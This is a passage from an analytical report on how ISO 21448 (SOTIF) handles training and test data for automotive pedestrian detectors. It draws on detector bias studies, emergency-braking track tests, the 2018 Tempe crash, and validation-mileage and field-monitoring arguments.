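|---|---|---|
| Bias and distortion | Both as examples of hazards | What counts as either |
| Amount of data | More data as an option after a failed self-verification | How much to collect, and when to stop |
| Sampling | Three sources, including "random" road driving | The share of each source, and the choice of places and times |
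| Representativeness | Coverage and diversity as subjects of the PFMEA | How to measure them, and the minimum |
| Annotation | A possible check | How many labels to check, and how many errors to tolerate |
| Pass marks | False-positive and false-negative rates as examples | The values, and the groups to which they apply |

A short calculation shows why the last entry matters. Suppose a verification database contains 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom are pushing a bicycle at dusk. The detector misses 60 of these 100 people (60%) and 99 of the other 9,900 (1%). Its overall false-negative rate is 159 in 10,000, or about 1.6%. If the limit is 2%, the team accepts a detector that misses most people pushing bicycles at dusk. Applying the same limit to each group would have led the team to reject the detector, but only if they had already identified people pushing bicycles at dusk as a group to test.

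A list in Annex F of the 2019 document could help with this. It gives factors for constructing scenarios, including seven kinds of weather, four times of day and six road conditions. A team could check how many of the 168 possible combinations occur in its recordings. However, ISO offers the list for finding events that trigger dangerous behaviour, and Annex G does not refer to it. Recording every combination would not solve the problem of the bicycle either. The only entry about pedestrians is a pedestrian who walks across the road, and ISO notes that the list is not comprehensive.

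Practitioners have described the resulting uncertainty. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study about safety-critical machine learning, found that four interviewees lacked guidelines and processes for selecting training data. Six had no requirements for the variety of the data and no criteria for its completeness. Their teams learned which data they needed through experience and experiment. The study also lists unsuitable safety standards among the main groups of challenges. At most ten interviewees gave these answers, which is weak evidence about a whole industry. Their complaints also extend beyond Annex G, but the items they lacked are largely the ones in the table.

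### Is there really only one sentence?

In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues argue that the 2019 text of the SOTIF standard "remains at system level" and makes no specific recommendation on data collection apart from the sentence about bias and distortion. The group, from companies and a research institute in aerospace, rail and the car industry, proposes a process for specifying and verifying datasets and tries it out on a system that recognises railway signals.

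None of the clauses in ISO 21448 that set normative objectives is about the dataset. The objectives apply to the function, though a company can meet one by improving its data.

The claim about a single sentence is less accurate. Picard and colleagues leave out the three sources of data, the annotation check, the qualification of tools, the separately collected database and the PFMEA with its list of examples. The database and the PFMEA directly concern how a team collects data, and the PFMEA, which comes after the sentence they quote, is the only technique that ISO expressly recommends. Their quotation also omits the preceding words "can lead to the need for", which makes a remark about a possible need look like an instruction.

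The criticism holds up on substance. An assessor could use the annex to check whether a second database and a PFMEA exist, but not to decide whether the database differs enough from the training data or whether the PFMEA covers the right questions. A company could pass both checks by filming the same street twice and filling in a one-page analysis.

Picard and colleagues also describe a more demanding text, the aviation standard DO-200B, which covers the processing of aeronautical data such as the navigation databases that guide aircraft. It relies on explicit requirements for seven qualities of the data (accuracy, resolution, assurance that nothing has corrupted the data, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format) but does not prescribe the data themselves. Further requirements cover the processing steps and the reviews and audits that check the result. A provider therefore has to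 state what "complete" means for its database before anyone can judge its completeness.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A reviewer can check the criterion "all runways and taxiways" of a country's airports against a list. No such list exists for everything a camera might see, so a statistical criterion has to replace completeness. They offer one by defining a representative sample as one that contains "key features with the same distribution of the actual population". A team would still have to choose the features and determine their distribution in traffic. But with a definition of this kind, readers of Annex G would at least have known what the data might be biased against.

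### What the 2022 edition adds

In the 2021 draft, the guidance has a new title, "Implications for machine learning", and fills section D.2 on pages 166 to 172, roughly three times the length of Annex G. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists Annex D.2 under the same title after the standard's publication. In the published edition, the whole of Annex D runs to about twenty pages, according to ISO's table of contents, and it remains informative.

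ISO sells the full text, but its free preview includes the definitions and the bibliography. None of the 34 definitions covers bias, distortion, datasets or training data. The bibliography suggests that the annex has grown to cover more on how to examine what a model has learned. It still lists Koopman and Wagner, now followed by a guide to explaining black-box models, a survey of ways to visualise what neural networks respond to, and a paper on "Clever Hans predictors". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people nearby. A detector that finds pedestrians by their orange shirts similarly relies on the wrong cue.

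ISO appears to list the entries in the order it cites them, because the next ones are about communication between vehicles, the subject of D.4. If so, these three belong to D.2, and the new section pays more attention to finding out what a model has learned. This would be a useful addition to the second database of 2019, since a team could discover the orange shirts by examining which parts of an image influence the detector's decision. It would not tell the team how to record better images. The bibliography is only indirect evidence, and D.2 may give advice on data without citing a source.

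Two second-hand accounts go further. According to Torc, the standard explicitly includes measurement data in the search for insufficiencies. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) appeared in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association for safety engineers. It states that standards such as the 2022 edition require training, validation and test datasets to be "good approximations of the real world" but offer no practical guidance on how to collect them.

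If they describe the text correctly, ISO now uses the real world as the reference for judging bias, whereas in 2019 it warned of bias without naming anything to compare the data with. But they cover several standards in a single sentence and cite no clause. "Require" is also too strong if the passage is in an annex. And they are not entirely independent of the earlier debate, because they work at Edge Case Research, a company with which Wagner has also been affiliated.

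The phrase doesn't resolve an old difficulty, because a dataset can approximate the real world in two ways. It can contain each situation as often as it occurs in traffic, but then it will have very few people with bicycles at dusk. Or it can cover the range of situations, with enough examples of each to learn from or to test, but then the proportions will be wrong. A team estimating how often its detector will fail on the road needs realistic proportions, or a way to correct for unrealistic ones, while a team searching for weaknesses needs the rare cases.

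Sahu and Carlan choose to search for weaknesses. They define a good test dataset as one that gives the system problematic inputs, and they add images until the data meet targets for several quality measures. One measure checks which combinations of conditions, such as weather and lighting, the dataset contains. The missing combinations can be absurd, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so the team has to filter them by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain.

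Starting from public datasets, they tried this on a component that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks in images. The same components scored lower on the enlarged test sets, as intended, because the additional images exposed weaknesses that the original ones had missed. Two manufacturers could thus apply the same pass mark to the same pedestrian detector and reach opposite decisions because only one of them had collected test images at dusk.

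## Do gaps and distortions in driving data lead to dangerous errors?

Pedestrian detectors miss some groups of people much more often than others, and some cars on the market brake for a pedestrian in one outfit but not in another. It is harder to show that training data cause these differences, because the camera, the model's design or the braking software could also be responsible.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

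The largest difference is between children and adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the pedestrians in 8,311 street images from four driving datasets by age and gender, then tested eight detectors on the images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. All eight missed children more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 26% of the children and 5% of the adults. At night, the average across all eight rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults.

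Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so their high miss rate raises the overall average by 0.6 percentage points.

The detectors missed women and men at almost equal rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of the women and 33.2% of the men. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

An earlier finding about skin tone has held up less well. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how eight detectors performed on people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K, a US driving dataset. It used average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or draws wrong boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the annotator's box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a required overlap of 0.5, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0% for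 lighter skin and 91.4% for darker skin. At 0.75, they were 67.1% and 55.9%.

The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. The sample included only 100 people with darker skin, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for this group could be off by up to 17 percentage points. Li and colleagues later tested 3,513 people from the same dataset with the looser overlap rule. The average miss rate was 0.4 percentage points higher for people with lighter skin.

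Newer detectors still perform unevenly, although the most detailed recent test did not cover age. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities. On average, the detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. People crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The miss rate was about 21 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, which can happen when a bicycle is between the person and the camera.

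For some groups, nobody can calculate a miss rate from the usual datasets because the annotations do not identify them. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) makes this point about age, which is why Li and colleagues had to add the labels themselves. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) make the same point about people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. The researchers filmed volunteers with these aids in a Montréal car park, labelled about 28,000 images in nine categories, and trained seven detectors on part of the dataset. The best reached an average precision of 49.5%, and the weakest 27.8%.

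These scores are a poor guide to whether a car would brake when it should, because they count it as an error if a detector confuses a person in a wheelchair with the person pushing it, and a car should brake for both. The recordings also cover a narrow range of people and conditions. The volunteers were graduate students who don't use such aids themselves, the camera was on a four-metre pole, and all the filming took place on one day. One of the three videos supplied images for training, validation and testing, so the detectors may do worse on people and places they have not seen.

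### Are the training data the cause?

A higher miss rate for children does not prove that the training recordings contained too few of them. Children also take up fewer pixels, and Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians detectors miss tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not compare children with adults who appear equally large in the image, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If size is the main problem, a sharper camera may help more than additional recordings.

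Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked the effect of size by repeating their analysis with only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. All the differences between poses kept the same direction.

Their results also suggest that a pose's rarity is a poor predictor of whether detectors will miss it. The detectors miss people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms are three times as common in the test images. People seen from behind are the easiest to detect, even though they are slightly rarer than people seen from the side or front. The proportions in the training data may have differed. Still, a team with a similar dataset that collected more of the rarest poses would have mostly added people the detector already handles well.

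Results at night provide better, though indirect, evidence that training data matter. In the test by Li and colleagues, three pedestrian detectors (ALFNet, CSP and MGAN) missed 27% to 29% of adults by day and 50% to 65% at night. The miss rate of Faster R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, rose from 4.5% to 7.3%. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of these three pedestrian detectors that were trained on CityPersons, which Li and colleagues describe as containing only daytime images. If Li and colleagues also used versions trained on CityPersons, one would expect a steep decline at night. But the pedestrian detectors also differ from Faster R-CNN in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

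To isolate the effect of training data, researchers can keep the model the same and change only the data. Khoshkdahan and colleagues came close to this when they took the small version of YOLOv12, which had been trained on general photographs, and trained it further on CityPersons. The table compares the model before and after this further training, counting only boxes the detector gave a confidence of at least 0.75.

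| Measure, in percentage points except the first row | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Extra misses with legs together, compared with legs apart or bent | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Extra misses with straight arms, compared with bent arms | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Extra misses from the side, compared with from behind | 7.7 | 11.5 |

Adding the CityPersons data clearly changed who gets missed. It reduced two differences and increased the one that matters most for people crossing the road. However, CityPersons differs from the original photographs in many ways, including the places, the cameras and the annotation rules, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the change.

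The BDD100K training images contain about 3.5 times as many labelled people with lighter skin as with darker skin. In ordinary training each example counts equally, so the larger group has more influence on the result. Wilson and colleagues instead counted errors on people with darker skin three times as heavily. At the strict overlap, the score for this group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%, but the score for people with lighter skin also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so most of the gap remained. Scores varied by two or three points between training runs, so the small reduction in the gap may be chance. If unequal numbers fully explained the gap, the weighting would probably have closed more of it.

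None of these studies removed a single condition from the training data and measured how much performance dropped. For the pedestrian detector, a team could train the same model on two datasets of equal size, one with people pushing bicycles at dusk and one without. It would repeat the training several times, because results vary by chance, and test every version on new recordings of that situation. The difference in miss rates would show the effect of this one gap.

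### When the labels disagree

The experiments so far concern bias, and there is less evidence about distortion. None of the studies above deliberately corrupted labels or changed only the camera, but Wilson and colleagues came across a difference between two labelling conventions.

One version of Faster R-CNN was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and another on BDD100K. Both were then tested on BDD100K images. The COCO version scored higher, 56.9% against 45.4%, under the looser requirement for overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. Under the stricter requirement, the BDD100K version scored higher, 18.8% against 16.0%. COCO has separate categories for objects such as umbrellas and suitcases, and its boxes around people generally leave them out, while the boxes in BDD100K often include them. A detector trained on COCO can therefore find a person with a suitcase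 but fail the stricter test because it has learned to draw the box around the person alone.

The disagreement would be harmless if the braking software only needed to know that someone is in the car's path. It could matter if the software estimated the person's position or width from the edges of the box. The same applies to whether annotators include the bicycle in the box when a person is pushing one. If some include it and others do not, the model learns from contradictory labels.

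Poor labels can also make it harder to measure bias. When Wilson and colleagues first tried to label skin tone, the same annotator gave different answers for the same small image. They then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which made the labels more consistent but excluded everyone far away. Li and colleagues also left out pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall and most of those who were partly hidden. Both tests therefore provide little evidence about people who are distant or partly hidden.

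### From missed boxes to missed braking

The scores above are for detectors alone, without tracking, other sensors or braking logic. Track tests cover the complete car but usually can't show why it fails to brake.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. The cars drove at 40 km/h at night towards an adult dummy crossing their path. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. In 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%.

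Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy wearing reflective strips, whatever the lighting, although strips in this position help human drivers recognise a moving person. Better lighting did not always help. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda slowed by 95% for the dummy in white under moderate street lighting, but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as strong.

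A training set with too few people in reflective clothing could explain these results, but Kidd and Spivey write that the reason is unclear. The strips may have broken up the human outline, and Kidd and Spivey consider both inadequate hardware and algorithms that handle variation poorly. They report nothing about the manufacturers' training data. Two of the three cars had radar as well as a camera, so at least one of the two that failed the test with the strips had radar, which did not prevent the failure.

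The US motoring association AAA tested full high-visibility outfits like those road workers wear. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), four cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road, as in a 2019 test. The table shows in how many night runs the car avoided the dummy.

| Car | 2019, standard clothing | 2025, standard clothing | 2025, high-visibility clothing |
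|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The newer cars did much better at night, and only the Honda did worse with the high-visibility outfit. By day the Honda stopped for the dummy in both outfits every time, so the problem seems to be the combination of darkness and reflective clothing. A dataset could contain many night images and many people in reflective clothing but few images of people in reflective clothing at night. AAA does not say whether Honda's data had this gap.

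The sample is also small. The Honda gave a warning in three of the five night runs with standard clothing and in none of the five with the high-visibility outfit. If clothing made no difference, all three warnings would fall in the standard-clothing runs by chance about one time in twelve. The result is more convincing alongside the IIHS test, in which a different Honda model also failed to react to reflective clothing.

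The Tesla's results show that a car that detects an obstacle won't necessarily brake for it. By day, with the dummy in standard clothing, the car gave a warning in all five runs, so it had evidently detected an obstacle, but it never applied emergency braking. In three runs it avoided the dummy only because it slowed when the driver released the accelerator, and in the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. Better training images of pedestrians might not have prevented these collisions.

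In an earlier AAA test of the same four models, the cars hit child dummies in 89% of runs and had a 60% failure rate with adult dummies, according to WhichCar, an Australian motoring site. But the child dummies ran into the road, which gives any system less time to react, so the comparison does not confirm the age difference that Li and colleagues measured.

Crash statistics measure harm more directly. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than cars without it. But at night on roads without streetlights, there was no difference in crash risk. The systems in that study may have been worse in the dark than the newer ones AAA tested.

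The braking systems had no measurable benefit on dark roads, but they did not measurably increase crashes there either, presumably because drivers could still brake. A missed detection is more dangerous in a car that drives itself, especially if the person meant to supervise it has stopped paying attention.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Li and colleagues cite an Uber incident of that year as a reminder of the risks of faulty driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Tempe crash and described several causes in its 2019 report.

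The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path correctly. The investigators also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software detected the danger, a one-second delay, built in to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, held back its response.

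The safety operator was looking at a mobile phone, and the Board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

In ISO 21448's terms, the software's lack of any provision for people outside crosswalks is an insufficiency of specification. Losing the record of the pedestrian's movement is a weakness in tracking and prediction. The Board did not attribute the crash to training data, though one could suspect that the software had learned from too few people pushing bicycles. Even with the wrong labels, a system that kept the record of her movement might have predicted that she was about to enter the car's path.

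Investigators would need the car's sensor recordings and access to the training data to show that a data gap contributed to a crash like this one. They could retrain the classifier with more examples of people pushing bicycles, leave the rest of the software unchanged, and replay the recordings to see whether the car would have braked in time. A manufacturer could test the effect of reflective strips in a similar way, by adding night images of people wearing them, retraining the detector and repeating the track test with the same car. If the car then stopped, the missing images would be a likely cause of the earlier failure. Estimating how many injuries the gap causes would also require knowing how often drivers meet people dressed this way at night and how often the drivers fail to brake themselves.

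## Can testing the finished vehicle make up for weak data?

A manufacturer could object that none of this calls for rules on training data. The car's behaviour puts people at risk, and a team can test that behaviour directly. On this view, if the finished car meets its acceptance criterion, it doesn't matter how the developers trained the detector.

Testing the finished vehicle can make up for weak data only if the tests expose how that data affected the car, which is difficult for rare situations. The case for judging the vehicle instead of its data still has some merit. A well-chosen dataset doesn't guarantee a good detector, and a mediocre detector may do little harm in a car whose radar can also start the braking. A rule about data could therefore reject safe cars and allow dangerous ones. The normative objectives of ISO 21448 also concern the function, and the standard covers datasets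 only in its guidance.

### The emergency brake that brakes for nothing

The standard shows how to turn an acceptance criterion (the tolerable risk) into a validation target (the test result that supports it). Its worked example, in Annex B of the 2019 version and section C.2 of ISO's 2021 draft, is an emergency braking system that activates without reason, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. For the 2019 version, ISO assumed a system that works between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g and reduces the speed by at most 50 km/h. The safety goal is to avoid unwanted braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds.

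A simulation puts two cars on a straight road at the same speed and makes the front one brake. It draws the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions. Many repetitions give *P*, the share of unwanted brakings that end in a collision. Traffic statistics supply *M*, the distance that all cars travel in a year, and *A*, the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The distance to validate is then

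*D* = *C* · (*M* / *A*) · *P*

where *C* is a coefficient that guards against setting the distance too low. ISO does this separately for each speed limit.

To take invented figures, 10 million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year cover 150 billion km in total. If they have 7,500 rear-end collisions in that year, the rate is one per 20 million km. If half of all unwanted brakings end in a collision and *C* is 1, the system is allowed to brake without reason at most once per 10 million km. At this rate, the end user's risk of a rear-end collision is no higher than in a car without the system. ISO calls the target a theoretical objective and adds that a false alarm in a customer's car still needs a separate judgement about countermeasures.

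In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the example in the 2022 edition. In their reading, unwanted braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, whether or not the braking leads to a crash. With the invented figures, this tightens the limit to one unwanted braking per 20 million km. They also think the example overstates the benefit of an emergency brake, because it weighs false alarms against all rear-end collisions, including those the brake cannot prevent.

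### Counting the people a detector misses

A test driver notices unwanted braking at once, but a missed detection can be harder to spot. When the detector misses a person, the driver brakes, and the recording may look like any other stop. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that such omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours.

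To count them, a team needs to know who was really there, for example from a second set of sensors or from annotators who review the recordings. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this reference data as an essential part of any perception test, and found no common methodology for carrying out such tests in real traffic.

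The team also has to decide which failures to count. As Putze and colleagues show, ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of functional insufficiency rely on the term. One team might count every person the detector misses for half a second. Another might count only the people the car would have hit if the test driver had not braked, and would therefore find fewer failures in the same detector. In the calculations below, a dangerous failure is a miss after which the car would have hit the person if the test driver had not intervened.

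### Why one event per 10 million kilometres takes 30 million

For the length of the test drive, ISO assumes that the events follow a Poisson distribution. If a car has on average λ dangerous events per kilometre, the probability of driving *N* kilometres without one is e^(−λ*N*). Suppose the team has driven *N* kilometres and seen nothing. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean drive would have had a probability of only 5%:

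e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

To show that the rate is below one event per 10 million km, the team therefore has to drive 30 million km without an event. A hundred cars each covering 500 km a day would need 600 days.

ISO gives the general formula τ = −ln(1 − α)/λ, where τ is the distance, α the confidence and λ the limit on the rate. The 2019 text mistakenly gives the conclusion as a rate above λ, but a drive without incidents supports a rate below λ. When α is 0.63, τ is 1/λ. At that confidence, 10 million km would be enough, but a car exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time, compared with 5% at 95% confidence. ISO asks for confidence levels that are "standard for the industry" but doesn't specify one.

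A single event lengthens the test to about 47 million km in total, because it raises the 95% upper limit to about 4.7/*N*. If the event comes within the first million km, about 46 million remain, which is more than the team would need if it started again from zero and had no events. ISO warns that early failures have this effect.

Even a good car might not complete the drive without an event. If its event rate were a tenth of the permitted rate, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one event in 30 million km.

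Betschinske and colleagues report that for higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives distances too long to drive in practice. They also list the Poisson model's assumptions, including that events are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance. The second assumption holds only if the mix of roads, light and people stays the same.

### When the test has the same gap as the training data

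Suppose a person pushes a bicycle across the road at dusk once per 100,000 km of ordinary driving, and the detector fails dangerously in 5% of these encounters. That is one dangerous failure per 2 million km, five times the permitted rate of one per 10 million. The table shows what happens on a test drive of 30 million km if there are no other dangerous failures.

| How often the test routes meet the condition | Encounters | Expected failures | Chance of a clean drive |
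|---|---|---|---|
| As often as ordinary driving | 300 | 15 | 0.00003% |
| Half as often | 150 | 7.5 | 0.06% |
| A tenth as often | 30 | 1.5 | 22% |
| A hundredth as often | 3 | 0.15 | 86% |

On representative routes the test works very well and the manufacturer's argument holds, because the team would discover the problem without knowing anything about the training data. On routes where the condition occurs a tenth as often, the car has about a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of passing, although it is five times as dangerous as the limit allows. The team would then report 95% confidence, and its calculation would be correct for the routes it drove.

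If the same crews record the training images and drive the validation routes, and every shift ends at five, both the images and the tests will include little driving at dusk. The tests can then miss the detector's poor performance at dusk.

ISO does address the choice of routes. In 2019 it asked for a rationale showing that the test inputs represent either general operation or a specific use case. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the normative objectives of clause 11 in the 2022 edition include representative coverage of the possible scenarios. The standard therefore sets firmer requirements for the data used to test a car than for the data used to train its detector.

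It is less clear how a team would show that its coverage is representative. ISO's 2019 example of a driving mix has 50% of the driving by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk. Speeds are up to 40 km/h for 60% of the driving and between 41 and 80 km/h for the rest. Dry weather with a clear sky makes up 65%, and five other kinds of weather have smaller shares, although the weather figures total only 97%. The example has no entry for pedestrians. A team could match every figure and still rarely encounter anyone with a bicycle if it did its dusk driving on a bypass.

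Matching the share of each condition separately can also get the combinations of conditions wrong. In winter many people travel home from work at dusk, so people with bicycles may be more common then than at noon. Multiplying the share of driving done at dusk by the average frequency of people with bicycles would then underestimate how often the two coincide. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the 2022 edition requires teams to account for this kind of dependence when they argue that a risk is low because the scenario is rare.

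A manufacturer that doesn't want to examine the training data therefore has to ask much the same questions about the test data: which conditions matter, how often they occur in traffic, and whether the recordings contain enough of them.

### Other kinds of test

The team doesn't have to rely on long drives alone. ISO's 2021 draft has about eight pages on reducing validation testing, slightly more than it has on machine learning.

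The separate verification database from Annex G can expose gaps in the training data only if it doesn't have the same gaps. Both could lack examples of normal driving, for instance, because people who know they are testing a camera may drive unusually carefully. To avoid this, ISO suggests telling the drivers that they are there to test the sound system.

Recorded images show what the camera saw on the original drive. If the new detector would have made the car brake earlier, the later images no longer match what the camera would have seen. Replaying them therefore tests the detector but not the braking of the complete car.

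When the team already suspects a problem, targeted tests are far more efficient than mileage. For example, the team can pull a dummy with a bicycle across a test track at dusk. If the detector fails in 5% of crossings, 60 crossings have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If this condition were the only source of dangerous failures, the limit of one per 10 million km would allow the detector to fail in 1% of encounters. 300 crossings without a failure would show that it meets this limit (by the rule of three divided by the number of trials). Those crossings would take a month at ten an evening, instead of 600 days.

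The calculation assumes that each crossing is an independent sample of the encounters that occur in traffic, but 300 crossings with the same dummy in the same coat do not meet that assumption. The team must also estimate how often the condition occurs, because targeted tests do not measure this. If it occurs once per 10,000 km instead of once per 100,000 km, the permitted failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the team needs 3,000 crossings instead of 300.

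An ISO example from 2019 shows how much can depend on this estimate. In it, a team has dealt with every known cause of unwanted braking in a radar-based emergency brake except a drinks can moving in front of the car. The team accepts the remaining risk because it assumes such cans are very rare, but the example includes no measurement of how rare they are.

Targeted tests also cover only the conditions someone has thought of, though ISO offers some useful prompts. Its list of rare conditions for extra data collection includes dusk and dawn for cameras, tunnels, the long shadows of a line of trucks, and snow thrown up by a snowplough. ISO also suggests testing around many vulnerable road users and names difficult places to drive, such as Naples and rush-hour Seoul.

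Simulation can produce combinations that nobody has recorded, without endangering anyone. ISO allows a team to replace some of the real driving with simulated kilometres and to specify the acceptable split itself. A simulated kilometre is as informative as a real one only if the simulator reproduces the errors that the real camera and detector would make. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests crucial because sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways that are hard to replicate. If a simulator draws every bicycle with a crisp outline, a billion simulated kilometres may not reveal that the detector performs poorly on blurred ones. The developers also choose which scenarios to simulate and how often, so they can overlook dusk there as well.

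Betschinske and colleagues examined the methods proposed for shortening real-world test drives. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving in real traffic. The supplier Continental, which would presumably benefit from shorter tests, funded the work.

### Retraining and the old test results

Suppose the track test reveals the problem, so the team records more people with bicycles at dusk and retrains the detector. Any kilometres the team had already driven without an event are evidence about the old detector, which the car no longer uses.

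In conventional software, an engineer can often show that changing one part leaves another unaffected. ISO relied on this in 2019, when it allowed teams to retest less if they had a proper rationale. For a release intended for production, it asked them to document the parts that the change did not affect and retest those that it did. A neural network can't be divided this way because training on new images can change every one of its parameters. In the experiment by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, further training reduced some differences between groups of pedestrians but increased the disadvantage of people seen from the side.

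Strictly speaking, the retrained detector starts with zero test kilometres. ISO 21448 asks the developer to define, before testing, which events restart the distance counter, but it doesn't specify whether retraining should. Under the standard, the average distance between unwanted behaviours should fall when developers add a feature and rise again as they fix the problems. Retraining could cause a similar drop without any new feature, and nobody would notice it if the old kilometres still counted.

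Stored recordings help considerably, because a team that kept the raw camera data can run the new detector on all the old drives in much less time than it took to drive them. ISO recommends this reuse and also calls for testing every release again on the triggering events that earlier tests uncovered. But the recordings still lack whatever the old routes missed, and any recording that the team has used for retraining is no longer an independent test. If the new detector recognises people in those recordings whom the old one missed, it may only have learned those images.

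Repeated attempts also make a clean drive more likely by chance. Suppose the retraining did not help, and the team tests each version on new routes where the condition occurs a tenth as often as in ordinary driving. Each attempt has a 22% chance of a clean drive, so the chance of at least one in three attempts is 53%. If the team reported only the last drive, it would overstate how much confidence the result justifies, so an assessor needs to see the failed attempts too.

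Some evidence remains valid after the detector is retrained. Braking distances, the behaviour of an independent radar and the frequency of people with bicycles at dusk don't depend on the detector's parameters. A team that keeps this evidence separate from the detector's results has less work to repeat.

### Monitoring cars on the road

The field monitoring that ISO added in clause 13 can uncover what the tests missed. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it is partly meant to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's risk estimate at release.

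Customers drive far more than any test fleet. A million cars that each cover 15,000 km a year drive about 41 million km a day, more than the 30 million km of the entire test drive. In the example, they would meet about 410 people with bicycles at dusk every day, and the detector would fail dangerously about 20 times a day, when the limit allows 4. These kilometres are also representative by definition, because they are the actual use of the cars.

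The manufacturer still has to learn of the failures. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that the standard suggests on-board recording for higher levels of automation, for example when the system makes an emergency reaction or the driver unexpectedly takes over. Such triggers work well for detecting unwanted braking. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang describe a procedure that searches recordings from city buses for moments when the emergency brake was active, then uses the collision risk and the driver's response to pick out possible false alarms.

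A search of this kind cannot find pedestrians for whom the brake never activated. The car could instead save images whenever the driver brakes hard without a warning from the system. This would capture some missed pedestrians, but also many late reactions to red lights, and someone would have to sort them. It would capture nothing if the driver also missed the pedestrian and didn't brake.

Storage, transmission capacity and the protection of personal data limit what cars can send back. Reichenbächer and colleagues therefore reduce each drive to a sequence of manoeuvres with a few numbers for speed and position. Such data could show how often a scenario occurs, which would help a team choose representative test routes. The data contain no images, so the team cannot use them to find out why a detector missed someone or to retrain it.

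Monitoring finds failures only after they happen on public roads, to people who never agreed to take part in a test. Attentive drivers will prevent many of the collisions, but not all. At 20 dangerous failures a day, about 600 more occur in each month between the first report and the software update. The update then installs a retrained detector in a million cars, and the manufacturer has to decide how much of that time to spend testing it.

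## Why does the standard stop short of dataset rules?

In the introduction, scope and training annex of the 2019 edition, ISO gave no reason for leaving out criteria for data collection. It gave none in the introduction and scope of the 2022 edition either. Most explanations are therefore inferences from how ISO built the standard, and some fit only one edition. There is also a technical obstacle, but it rules out fewer kinds of rules than one might expect.

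### What ISO and its experts have said

The closest thing to an official reason is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). ISO writes there that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because AI has so many applications and the state of the art moves so fast. The document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

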